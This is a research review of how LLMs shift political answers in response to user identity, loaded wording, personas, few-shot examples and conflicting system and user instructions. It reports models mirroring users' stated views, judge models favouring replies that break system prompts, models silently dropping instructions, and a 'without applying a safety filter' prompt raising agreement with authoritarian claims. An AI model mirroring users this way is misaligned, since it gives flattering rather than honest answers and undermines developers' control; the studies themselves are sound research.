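In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary biographies, such as a liberal Black man in his forties with a secondary education. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They combined a liberal, conservative or neutral ideology with different races, genders, ages and levels of education to make 2,700 profiles, and followed each with questions from national election surveys.

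Stated ideology had the largest effect in all eight models with usable results. On a five-point scale, answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). Ideology accounted for 10–37% of the variation left after allowing for the other factors, while every other attribute accounted for less than 2%. The models therefore responded much more to a political label than to characteristics that only correlate with political views.

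### Loaded words and built-in assumptions

A user's wording can reveal which side they are on, even without biographical details. In another POLI-SHIFT experiment, ten models answered pairs of questions that proposed the same policy in different terms. In one pair about British military aid, one question refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation".

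Changing the terms reversed the model's position in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for the three closed models. Both figures are averages across two answer formats.

| Models | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% |

Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed its answer in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The free-text rates are less certain because they depend on which model judges the answers. For the open-weight models, the rate ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across judges.

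The paired terms don't always mean the same thing. Calling the war "unprovoked" is a claim about how it began, and a model that accepts the claim may reasonably support more aid. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as sensitivity to loaded wording.

The team also tested premises, which are assumptions built into a question. The average effect was 1.14 points, compared with 0.74 for terms, but the multiple-choice part of this result is hard to interpret. Models rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with separate statements from each side. One pro-immigration statement is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and one anti-immigration statement is that immigration depresses wages. The team reversed the scores for anti-immigration statements so that a high number always meant a pro-immigration answer.

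Across all topics, the open-weight models' average agreement was 4.29 with statements from one side and 2.47 with statements from the other. Reversing the second score gives 6 − 2.47 = 3.53, so the premise effect is 4.29 − 3.53 = 0.76. This equals 4.29 + 2.47 − 6, the amount by which the two agreement scores together exceed two neutral answers. A model that tends to agree with any statement would therefore show a premise effect even if its politics never changed. The comparison of terms avoids this problem because both questions in a pair propose the same policy, so a tendency to agree cancels out.

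In the free-text version, the premise was part of the question, as in "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" A model that simply answers this will list ways immigration harms workers, and a judge will score the reply as anti-immigration. The effect reached 2.21 points for Mistral Large. This is a good measure of how one-sided the user's answer will be, but it doesn't show that the model would now support a different policy. Asking a neutrally worded policy question afterwards would test that.

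### Which users get an answer

A user's politics can also determine whether a model takes a position at all. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six models, through the developers' APIs or on local machines. Over seven messages, a user who never named a party made small talk, gave an opinion on a topic, reacted to the model's replies and summed up. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and twice pressed for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer they wanted.

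The table shows the model's positions on abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The last column shows the average change in position per step, over the four steps from a strongly conservative user to a strongly liberal one.

| Model | Answers that took no position | Shift per step towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 1.53 |
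| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 answered almost everyone, and its average position ranged from 4.82 for strongly conservative users to 8.40 for strongly liberal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Claude's positions were moderate on average, so a test that scores refusals as neutral would show no difference between these groups of users.

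The shifts are less certain for models that rarely answered. Timoneda tested this by scoring every refusal at whichever extreme would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's shift remained under this very demanding test.

The same models behaved differently on other topics. All six followed the user's opinion on pineapple on pizza, so inability to adapt doesn't explain their reticence on abortion. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. On climate change, four gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Gemma took a position in just over half of its answers to sceptics. Grok's score fell from 9.64 to 6.78 out of 10, where 10 is the scientific consensus, when the user was strongly sceptical. Claude's special treatment of conservatives didn't extend to Catalan independence, on which it refused 96% of the time regardless of the user.

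The pattern can also change with a new release. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers on abortion shifted toward the views of both liberal and conservative users, averaging 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones. In July, Grok 4.3 still shifted toward conservatives' views but gave liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7. Most of this change is lost in the overall averages, which were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3 with refusals counted as 5.

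### Pressing and arguing over several turns

Timoneda also had two judge models score the replies that came before the direct question on abortion. DeepSeek and Mistral leaned further towards the user's view each time the user stated it. Each step of user identity shifted DeepSeek's score by 0.35 points after the first statement and 1.08 after the fourth, and Mistral's by 0.31 and 1.02. After the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. Both models then declined to take a position in about three quarters of their answers to the direct question, after the user had already read replies that took a side.

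The user's statements became stronger over the conversation, so the growing shift may reflect their strength as well as their number. Having the user repeat the same mild opinion four times would help separate the two effects.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás et al., 2026) compares the effects of asking an assistant for its opinion and arguing for one. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants about 38 topics, in Brazilian Portuguese. The user either asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence or argued for a side without ever asking. The team counted a topic as mirrored if the assistant ended up agreeing with a user who supported a claim and, in a separate conversation, with a user who opposed it.

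The median assistant mirrored the user on 50% of topics when the user asked and 79% when the user argued. Nogueira and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold increase, but the medians differ by a factor of only 1.6. Individual results varied widely:

| Assistant | Mirrored when asked | Mirrored when argued with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% |
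| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% |

Kimi K2's resistance to five turns of argument may not extend to other cues, such as a user mentioning a political party. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, the models that shifted most in response to a user's identity tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion.

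Both kinds of conversation lasted five turns, so the comparison shows the effect of arguing rather than of conversation length. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that a user's arguments shifted models' positions in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. The judge in the Brazilian experiment counted conceding the user's points as agreement, even if the assistant never gave an opinion. Some of the mirroring may therefore be the assistant politely acknowledging good arguments, although some models also mirrored users on vaccines and evolution.

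### Why a conservative user had the larger effect

Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shifted their answers much more for users who said they were conservative than for users who said they were progressive. They put "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat". Of the 500 questions that most divide the two parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% without either sentence. The conservative sentence cut this to 14–43%, and the progressive one raised it to 85–93%. Measured by Wasserstein distance, the conservative sentence moved answers 0.081 towards Republicans and the progressive one moved them 0.010 towards Democrats, a ratio of 8.0.

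All six models showed the imbalance, but its size is unreliable because the leftward shift is so close to zero. Another analysis of the same answers gave a ratio of about 13, and the average leftward shift disappeared over four repeated runs. The ratio is only about three to one when measured by the number of questions whose answers changed sides.

One explanation is that the models start on the left and have less room to move further left. The distance measure tightens this limit. Suppose 70% of Democrats answer "Yes" to a question and 30% answer "No". A model that answers "Yes" is 0.30 away from them, because 30% of the probability would have to move to make the two distributions match, and it can't get any closer with a single answer. If it switches to "No", the distance rises to 0.70. A progressive user therefore can't produce a measurable shift on this question, while a conservative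 user can produce a large one.

The share of questions that changed sides also fits this explanation. A model in the middle of each reported range starts closer to Democrats on 73.5% of questions, so a progressive user could shift at most the other 26.5%. That user shifts 15.5 percentage points, or 58% of those questions. A conservative user shifts 45 of the possible 73.5 points, or 61%.

Törnberg and Schimmel favour the explanation that models already assume the user leans left, so the label "progressive Democrat" adds little information. The models mostly inferred that an unidentified user was a researcher or pollster. For 30 divisive questions, the team also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear.

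| Asker | Models guessed that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 87% |
| No identity given | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 19% |

The team acknowledges that these guesses may not show why the models answer as they do. A model that leans towards the Democratic answer might simply guess that the asker does too. When models rated the unnamed asker's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost in the middle.

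Another of the team's tests suggests that the answers don't lean left mainly because the models assume a progressive user. If they did, describing the user as "an ordinary American" or a retiree should have moved the answers to the right. These descriptions moved them by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican on the same questions. The test isn't decisive, because the models may predict that ordinary Americans also want the Democratic answer, and the team didn't query the models about this.

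The models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right for a conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel treat this as a sign that models adapt to their audience, arguing that if models were merely following instructions, the strongly left-leaning ones would resist more. But "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request to answer like a Republican. Models that followed such a request would all end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would move the most. Both explanations fit the correlation, and with only six models it could plausibly be due to chance.

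Other experiments found no such imbalance. In POLI-SHIFT, liberal biographies moved answers further than conservative ones in six of eight models. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, shifted 0.46 points for liberal biographies and 0.16 for conservative ones. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, GPT-5.5 moved from its answer to a user who had revealed nothing by 1.6 points for strongly liberal users and 2.0 for strongly conservative ones.

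The POLI-SHIFT result may differ because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues measured these shifts from a user described as politically neutral. If models assume that an unidentified user is on the left, describing the user as neutral would correct that assumption, so describing the user as liberal would then change the answers more. Comparing answers to neutral and unidentified users would test this. However, the studies also used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

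Törnberg and Schimmel's published data would allow a more direct test. On 23–30% of the divisive questions, the models started closer to Republicans, so they had plenty of room to move left. If the size of a shift depends on the room available, a progressive user should shift these answers about as far as a conservative user shifts the rest. If the models already assume a progressive asker, a progressive user should hardly shift them. Researchers would need to select the questions from one run and measure the shifts in another, because some answers will have been closer to Republicans by chance and would move back without any cue.

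## Labels, descriptions and example answers compared

Someone who wants left-wing answers from a model can name the ideology, describe it, list its positions or show the model sample answers. Researchers first tried short cues that identified a group or an ideology, which had little effect on the models of the time.

### Early results with short labels

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried to make nine early models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs answer like members of 22 American groups, including Republicans and Jewish people. The models answered 500 contentious survey questions, each preceded by a short text that identified the group in one of three ways.

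| Form | How it conveys that the speaker is a Democrat |
|---|---|
| QA | A multiple-choice survey question about party, with "Democrat" as the answer |
| BIO | A question about the speaker's background, with an answer in free text |
| PORTRAY | An instruction to pretend to be a Democrat |

Only PORTRAY tells the model what to do. With QA and BIO, the model has to infer that the same person is still answering.

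The score is 1 minus the ratio of the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's to the largest possible distance, so 1 is a perfect match. Most models moved modestly closer to the group they were imitating. The gains were about the same size for every group, so a model that matched liberals better than conservatives before steering still did afterwards.

Even these modest gains are inflated, because the team kept whichever form worked best on each question. Suppose QA scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two questions, BIO scores 0.70 on both, and PORTRAY scores 0.60 and 0.80. Each form averages 0.70, but picking the best one for each question gives 0.80. The unsteered score involved no such selection. This method also doesn't show which form worked best overall.

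The scoring could also be too harsh. One of the models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Because real groups are divided, a model like that can score badly even if it picks a group's most popular answer every time.

Bianchi and colleagues cite *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that labels such as "left-wing" steer models inconsistently. The study mainly measures where models stand on separate topics. Eleven open models wrote ten news headlines on a topic such as same-sex marriage, then ten in favour and ten against. Bang and colleagues compared the wording of the first set with the other two to see which it resembled more. The method therefore relies on models following labels that name a side on a single topic.

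The models leaned liberal on reproductive rights and more conservative on immigration, which suggests one reason a broad label might work poorly. "Pro same-sex marriage" states a position, but a model given the label "left-wing" has to work out a position on every topic, including those where its usual answers lean right. However, spelling out nine positions made little difference in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment.

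Labels have more effect on many later models, including GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the large models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested. But GPT-4.1 hardly responded to a one-sentence role, so a label won't necessarily work on a recent model.

Short prompts also had little effect on reward models, the models developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven of them and found no evidence that prompting could steer them away from their existing social biases. Reward models score text instead of writing it, so the result doesn't directly apply to chatbots.

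### What a fuller description adds

Debevc and colleagues tested short labels and longer descriptions on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. The labels named only a political affiliation, while the descriptions set out the persona's economic and social principles in several sentences. The team wrote five wordings of each and placed the text directly before the question.

In the larger models, the long descriptions generally moved answers further towards the ends of the economic axis. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, they made no difference. The team suggests that small models can't combine a detailed description with each new question, but these models barely followed the short or the long personas, so there was little effect for extra detail to increase. The table combines both versions and shows the share of economic answers that pointed in the requested direction (chance is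 50%).

| Model | Libertarian-left persona | Libertarian-right persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 79% | 76% |

The long descriptions had both more words and more political content than the labels. Testing a description of the same length that only restated the label would show whether the stated principles caused the difference.

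Even with a detailed description, the model has to work out how it applies to each question. With the authoritarian-left persona, the models above 1 billion parameters gave left-wing answers to 74% of economic questions on average, but authoritarian answers to only 48% of social ones. An automatic check found refusals in just 0.04% of their written explanations on social questions, so refusals don't explain the lower figure. In one explanation, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. This is a reasonable reading of "left", but rejecting the statement is scored as libertarian on the questionnaire. Example answers to similar social questions would show the model the persona's social views more directly.

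An instruction can also move the score without mentioning an ideology. Some of the team's prompts told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this instruction was associated with a score 0.59 to 3.12 points more authoritarian in all 12 model variants. Agreement rose most for statements about racial superiority, the efficiency of one-party states and astrology. The astrology result suggests that the models were becoming more inclined to agree with statements in general rather than adopting an authoritarian outlook.

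Debevc and colleagues also ran the Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. They compared four models in six conditions, five with a persona and one without, which gave 24 comparisons. With reasoning, social scores varied less between prompt wordings in all 24 comparisons, and economic scores varied less in 16.

Reasoning also moved economic scores left by an average of 0.33 points. This shift is small compared with those that personas can cause. It may not come from the reasoning itself, because each mode was run with its recommended settings, which differ in randomness and maximum reply length.

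### Direct, third-person and interview formats

A persona's format can matter even when its content stays the same. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared three formats in five open models. The direct format tells the model "You are a Hispanic woman", and the third-person format begins "Think of a Hispanic woman". In the interview format, an interviewer asks about the person's identity, the person answers, and the model continues as that person. The prompts stated race and gender in ordinary words, listed them as categories, or implied them through a title and surname.

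The models answered 100 of the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the real group's answers and those of OLMo 2 7B, the best-performing model. Lower distances are better, and random answers score 0.25.

| Race and gender | Direct | Third-person | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary words | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| As categories | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
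| Implied by a name | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The interview format brought opinions slightly closer to the group's, but only when the prompt stated race and gender explicitly. It resembles the BIO form, in which the model also continues after an answer about identity. The two largest Llama and Gemma models did worse than random answers on this measure. The likely reason for Llama 3.3 70B is that it put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases, the same problem that affected text-davinci-003. It was still good at identifying the majority opinion.

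The formats differed more when the models described themselves in free text. Although all the prompts were in English and none asked for another language, Gemma 3 27B wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions as a Hispanic person in a language other than English when the direct format stated the identity in ordinary words. The figure was 69.5% with the third-person format and zero with the interview format, which also reduced other signs of stereotyping. Lutz and colleagues argue that explicit descriptors can trigger stereotypes.

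A political label such as "You are a conservative" might produce a similar caricature, with answers more uniform than those of real conservatives. The team expects that its findings about format can be adapted to political leaning, but its personas covered only race and gender. Debevc and colleagues cite the study as evidence that detailed descriptions work better than labels, although it compared formats rather than amounts of detail. The study also placed every persona in the user message, so it didn't test whether the best format depends on placement.

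### How models learn from example answers

Few-shot examples contain no instruction. A model's training text includes many repeated patterns, such as quizzes, interviews and questionnaires that one person has filled in. To predict what comes next in such a text, the model has to use what the earlier parts have in common. If a prompt contains several questions with left-wing answers, the likely continuation is another left-wing answer. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so the effect ends when they are removed from the prompt.

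The difficulty is that several rules may fit the same examples. Here are four invented questions with left-wing answers:

- Should the state provide free healthcare? Yes.
- Should the death penalty be abolished? Yes.
- Should gun sales be restricted? Yes.
- Should the rich pay more tax? Yes.

If the example answers are all left-wing and all "Yes", a model could conclude that it should give left-wing answers or that it should always answer "Yes". Both rules give "Yes" to "Should the state cap rents?". For "Should landlords set rents freely?", the left-wing rule gives "No" and the always-"Yes" rule gives "Yes".

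Suppose a model starts out giving the two rules equal weight, and each rule produces its expected answer 90% of the time. Four "Yes" answers fit both rules equally well, with a probability of 0.9⁴ under each, so the weights stay at 50% each. The probability of "Yes" on the landlord question is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.50, so the examples appear to have had no political effect.

If we reverse two of the sample questions, for instance to ask whether the death penalty should be kept and whether anyone should be able to buy a gun, the left-wing answers to those two become "No". The four sample answers still have a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561 under the left-wing rule, but only 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0081 under the "always yes" rule. The left-wing rule is now 81 times as likely, with a weight of about 99%, and the probability of "Yes" on the landlord question falls to 0.11.

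The table adds right-wing examples, for which the competing rule is "always no". It shows p(yes), the probability of a "Yes".

| Sample answers | "Should landlords set rents freely?" | "Should the state cap rents?" |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing, all "Yes" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Right-wing, all "No" | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Left-wing, two "Yes" and two "No" | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Right-wing, two "Yes" and two "No" | 0.89 | 0.10 |

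With unbalanced examples, the left-minus-right shift is zero on the landlord question and 0.80 on the rent cap, even though both questions concern the same policy. With balanced examples, the shifts are −0.78 and 0.80. The same model can therefore look impossible or very easy to steer, depending on how the researcher words the test question.

Bianchi and colleagues mixed in reversed questions at random, which balances the answers on average but not in every prompt. Selecting exactly two "Yes" and two "No" answers each time would be safer. Even with balanced answers, if all the examples concern public spending, a model may learn only to favour spending and have no guidance on abortion or drugs. Examples from several policy areas make such a narrow rule less likely to fit.

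### A single example in a test of economics

A prompt with only one example can't be balanced, because it contains only one answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested one-example prompts on questions with a correct answer in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. Models read a short description of an economic setting and predicted whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The correct answer was the finding of a study in a leading economics or finance journal.

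The team focused on 878 questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and where the published finding matched one side's expectation. For example, free-market supporters would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while supporters of intervention would expect employment to hold up. When given no example, 20 models averaged 70.3% accuracy on questions where the finding matched the interventionist expectation and 59.8% where it matched the free-market one.

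The researchers then put one solved example before the question, from a similar area of economics, with an answer that matched either the interventionist or the free-market view. If the example shifts a model's ideology, an interventionist example should raise accuracy on questions with an interventionist finding and lower it on those with a free-market finding. The table gives the accuracy of five models.

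| Model | Interventionist finding: interventionist example | Interventionist finding: free-market example | Free-market finding: interventionist example | Free-market finding: free-market example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.1% | 63.9% | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 55.9% | 51.3% | 48.1% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 70.9% | 80.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 67.7% | 62.2% | 68.0% |
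| GPT-4o mini | 50.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 50.4% |

GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3 14B shifted toward the example's ideology, while GPT-4o mini shifted away from it. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with interventionist examples whether the correct answer was interventionist or free-market, and Llama 3.3 70B did better with free-market examples, so neither pattern looks like a change of ideology. Only seven of the 20 models showed the pattern expected from ideological steering, and about five would if the direction of each effect were random.

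The average effects were also small. Models from closed developers were more accurate after an interventionist example than after a free-market one, by 4.0 percentage points on questions with an interventionist finding and 0.4 points on questions with a free-market finding. If interventionist examples improved accuracy regardless of the finding, they would raise both differences equally, so half the gap between the differences measures the ideological effect, or (4.0 − 0.4) / 2 = 1.8 points. For open models, the differences were 1.8 and −1.8 points, which also gives an effect of 1.8 points.

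Results for individual models are noisy because each condition had only 125–158 question-example pairs. A difference between two conditions therefore has a standard error of about six points. The 18-point difference for Qwen 3 14B is probably real, but most of the others could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also found that an example on the correct side didn't reliably raise accuracy compared with giving no example. This comparison is less informative because the figures without an example come from a different set of questions.

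Examples may still change political opinions despite these results. The task had a correct answer and the models were given a description of the setting, so they didn't need the example's ideology to answer. Some models may also have copied the example's answer, such as "lowered", regardless of its ideology. Using several examples with different answers would make copying easier to detect.

### Five example answers and a written persona

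Bianchi and colleagues put political examples only in the user prompt, while *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports an experiment that put them in the system prompt. The paper is mainly about fine-tuning (additional training on a small set of texts), with prompts as a comparison. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a system message containing five questions and answers, each answer about 150 words. The message presented the answers as the model's own earlier replies and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values "across all topics -- not just economics".

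A judge model then rated replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows the change from GPT-4.1's unsteered score, averaged over five random selections of examples. Positive numbers indicate shifts to the left.

| Content of the five examples | Same subject | Average over ten other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| Left-leaning economics | +0.17 | About +0.15 |
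| Snobbish praise of classical music | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Appreciation of all kinds of music | +0.17 | About +0.16 |

On new economics questions, both the right-leaning and the left-leaning examples moved GPT-4.1 in the intended direction. The right-leaning examples produced 81% of the shift that fine-tuning caused, and the left-leaning ones produced 71%. On other subjects, such as crime, medicine and the environment, only the left-leaning examples had much effect.

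GPT-4.1's starting position can't explain this difference, because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. Examples praising classical music also moved answers on other subjects to the left by 0.11, although such praise isn't left-wing. The examples and the instruction about "values" may have made GPT-4.1 more likely to give opinions, which usually lean left. In that case, the economics examples would have had two effects on other subjects: a shift of about 0.08 in the direction of the examples and a shift of about 0.07 to the left regardless of their content. Together, these would give +0.15 for the left-leaning examples and −0.01 for the right-leaning ones. Five politically balanced economics answers in the same format would test this explanation.

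The team also presented the same examples as earlier turns in the conversation and describes the resulting shifts as similar in direction and range. Example answers can therefore steer a model from the system prompt, but they also work outside it. This only partly fills the gap in Bianchi and colleagues' design, because earlier turns include replies marked as the assistant's own, whereas Bianchi and colleagues put all their examples inside one user message. Shifts described as similar could also differ moderately in size.

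The researchers also tried a written persona, which began "You are an economist whose analytical framework emphasizes market efficiency". GPT-4.1 adopted the dry, technical tone of an academic economist, but its political views shifted less, and less coherently, than with the example answers. Its replies on other subjects also read like an academic's.

This comparison favoured the examples. They came with an instruction to apply the same values to every topic, and the team acknowledges that the examples have less effect without it. The persona was the prompt the team had used to write the economics training answers, so it described a professional approach to economics and prohibited partisan vocabulary. Following it closely would have been unlikely to make a model conservative on crime. The five examples also contained about 750 words of answers. Bućan and colleagues' political personas were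 much shorter, but they described a whole worldview and had large effects.

In another test in the same paper, a direct instruction had a far greater effect than examples. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious and then measured related attitudes and preferences. These appeared at an average rate of 31.5% after fine-tuning, 27.4% with ten example answers in the prompt, and 82.3% with an instruction to pretend to be conscious. The subject isn't political, but the result shows that examples don't always have a stronger effect than an instruction that names the desired behaviour.

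### Which form has the most effect

No experiment has compared labels, descriptions and examples on the same models while keeping their political content equal, so any ranking is provisional. For large recent models, the evidence is strongest for describing a complete worldview. Such descriptions have produced large shifts in models from several developers, and they give the model principles to apply to questions that the prompt doesn't mention. A label often moves these models in the intended direction and needs only a few words, but it leaves more for the model to interpret.

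Example answers are most useful when the new questions resemble them, as they did in the economics part of the GPT-4.1 experiment. They can also convey a position that has no familiar name, such as support for high taxes combined with strict policing. They are a poor choice for a broad ideology unless they cover several subjects.

None of these forms works reliably on models with only a few billion parameters. Descriptions add little to labels, and examples may only change how readily these models answer "Yes", although Gemma 2 was an exception.

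More examples generally produce a larger shift, and in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment the shift grew steadily from one example to nine. But the number needed depends on what each example contains. A "Yes" to a question about the death penalty is compatible with many outlooks, so a model needs several such answers to tell them apart. A 150-word answer also gives reasons, which may be why five were enough to produce most of the shift that fine-tuning did in GPT-4.1 on economics.

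## Tests of which prompt wins when instructions conflict

A system prompt might tell a model to answer as a socialist while a user asks it to answer as a conservative. Many model developers train their models to follow the system prompt in such conflicts (instruction priority). If that training works badly, system prompts might have less influence on a model's politics than developers expect. Researchers have mostly tested instruction priority with simple demands, such as which language to write in, so the results are only indirect evidence about opinions.

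### The published ranking

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec, a document describing how it wants its models to behave. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system messages from OpenAI, messages from an application's developer, messages from the user, and results from tools such as web search. In this scheme, a system prompt from a business or a researcher ranks as a developer message.

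B starts as the set of all possible replies, and the rule narrows it by applying each source's instructions in order of rank. C is the set of replies that satisfy a given source's instructions. If B and C overlap, B shrinks to the overlap, B ∩ C. If they don't, the model should ignore the lower-ranked instruction, and B stays the same. In the invented examples below, the system prompt is always "Answer as a socialist".

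| User message | Do the instructions conflict? | Reply under the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| "Should the state cap rents? Answer in French." | No | A socialist's answer, in French |
| "Answer as a conservative. Should the state cap rents?" | Yes | A socialist's answer |
| "I'm a conservative. Should the state cap rents?" | No | A socialist's answer |

The last message contains a fact and a question but no instruction about which view to take, so if the model gives a conservative answer, sycophancy is a more likely cause than a mistake about whose instruction takes priority.

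The Model Spec also sets defaults, which apply when nobody asks for anything else. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user's manner can change the tone or style of a reply, but only an explicit instruction should override objectivity. A hint about the user's politics should therefore not change the substance of an answer. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found its ranking of instructions "fundamentally unchanged". *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to describing how their models should rank user instructions against the system prompt, so other companies may publish similar rules.

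### How developers train the ranking

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the ranking in 2024. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), they trained models to follow lower-ranked requests that were compatible with the higher-ranked instruction and to ignore those that conflicted with it. Without the compatible examples, a model could do well by ignoring users altogether.

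Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini further with reinforcement learning. Each task starts with a higher-ranked instruction, such as a rule that every reply must include the word "kiwi". A second model writes a lower-ranked message that conflicts with it, and GPT-5 mini produces several replies. A short program checks each reply for the word, and the training makes replies that pass more likely. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure.

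On a separate test of conflicts between system and user messages, the model's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score on conflicts between developer and user messages rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary chat, where the share of comparisons it won against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

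The team used programs to check replies because judge models can misjudge conflicts. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judges often preferred a reply that followed the user and broke the system prompt, and most did worse than random guessing on one set of conflicts. Training a model on such verdicts would make it less likely to follow its system prompt. But a program that looks for "kiwi" can't detect whether an essay is socialist, so training with these programs affects political personas only if the model generalises from much simpler rules.

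### Conflict tests on models from 2024

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) put one demand in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user prompt. They used six pairs of demands, such as English or French, capitals or lowercase, and at least 300 words or fewer than 50. They tested each pair on 100 writing tasks, running each task twice so that each demand appeared once in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 tests. The table shows how often six models obeyed the system prompt's demand in the simplest version of the test.

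| Model | A single demand, no conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with "You must always follow this constraint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The models could follow the demands but seldom gave the system prompt priority. They mentioned the conflict in only 0.1% to 20.3% of replies, so a developer would usually get no warning that the model had dropped an instruction.

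Since each demand appeared as often in the system prompt as in the user prompt, a model's bias toward long answers or English can't explain the low averages. Order might explain some of them, because the user's demand always came later, in the same message as the task. A model that followed the most recent instruction, regardless of who wrote it, would fail this test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IHEval*, added a comparison that makes their test more useful here. They gave 13 models the same instructions in a single user message, then divided them between the system and user prompts, and finally added a conflicting instruction. Across nine tasks, GPT-4o's score fell from 91.9 in the single message to 70.0 in the conflict, Qwen 2 72B's from 87.6 to 47.8, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 92.3 to 14.0. Some of those tasks involve passwords or tool results. The closest to an ordinary disagreement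 between developer and user is a single-turn task with formatting rules:

| Model | Rules in the user message | Rules in the system prompt | Rules in the system prompt, user contradicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 85.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.3 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81.4 | 82.1 | 35.8 |
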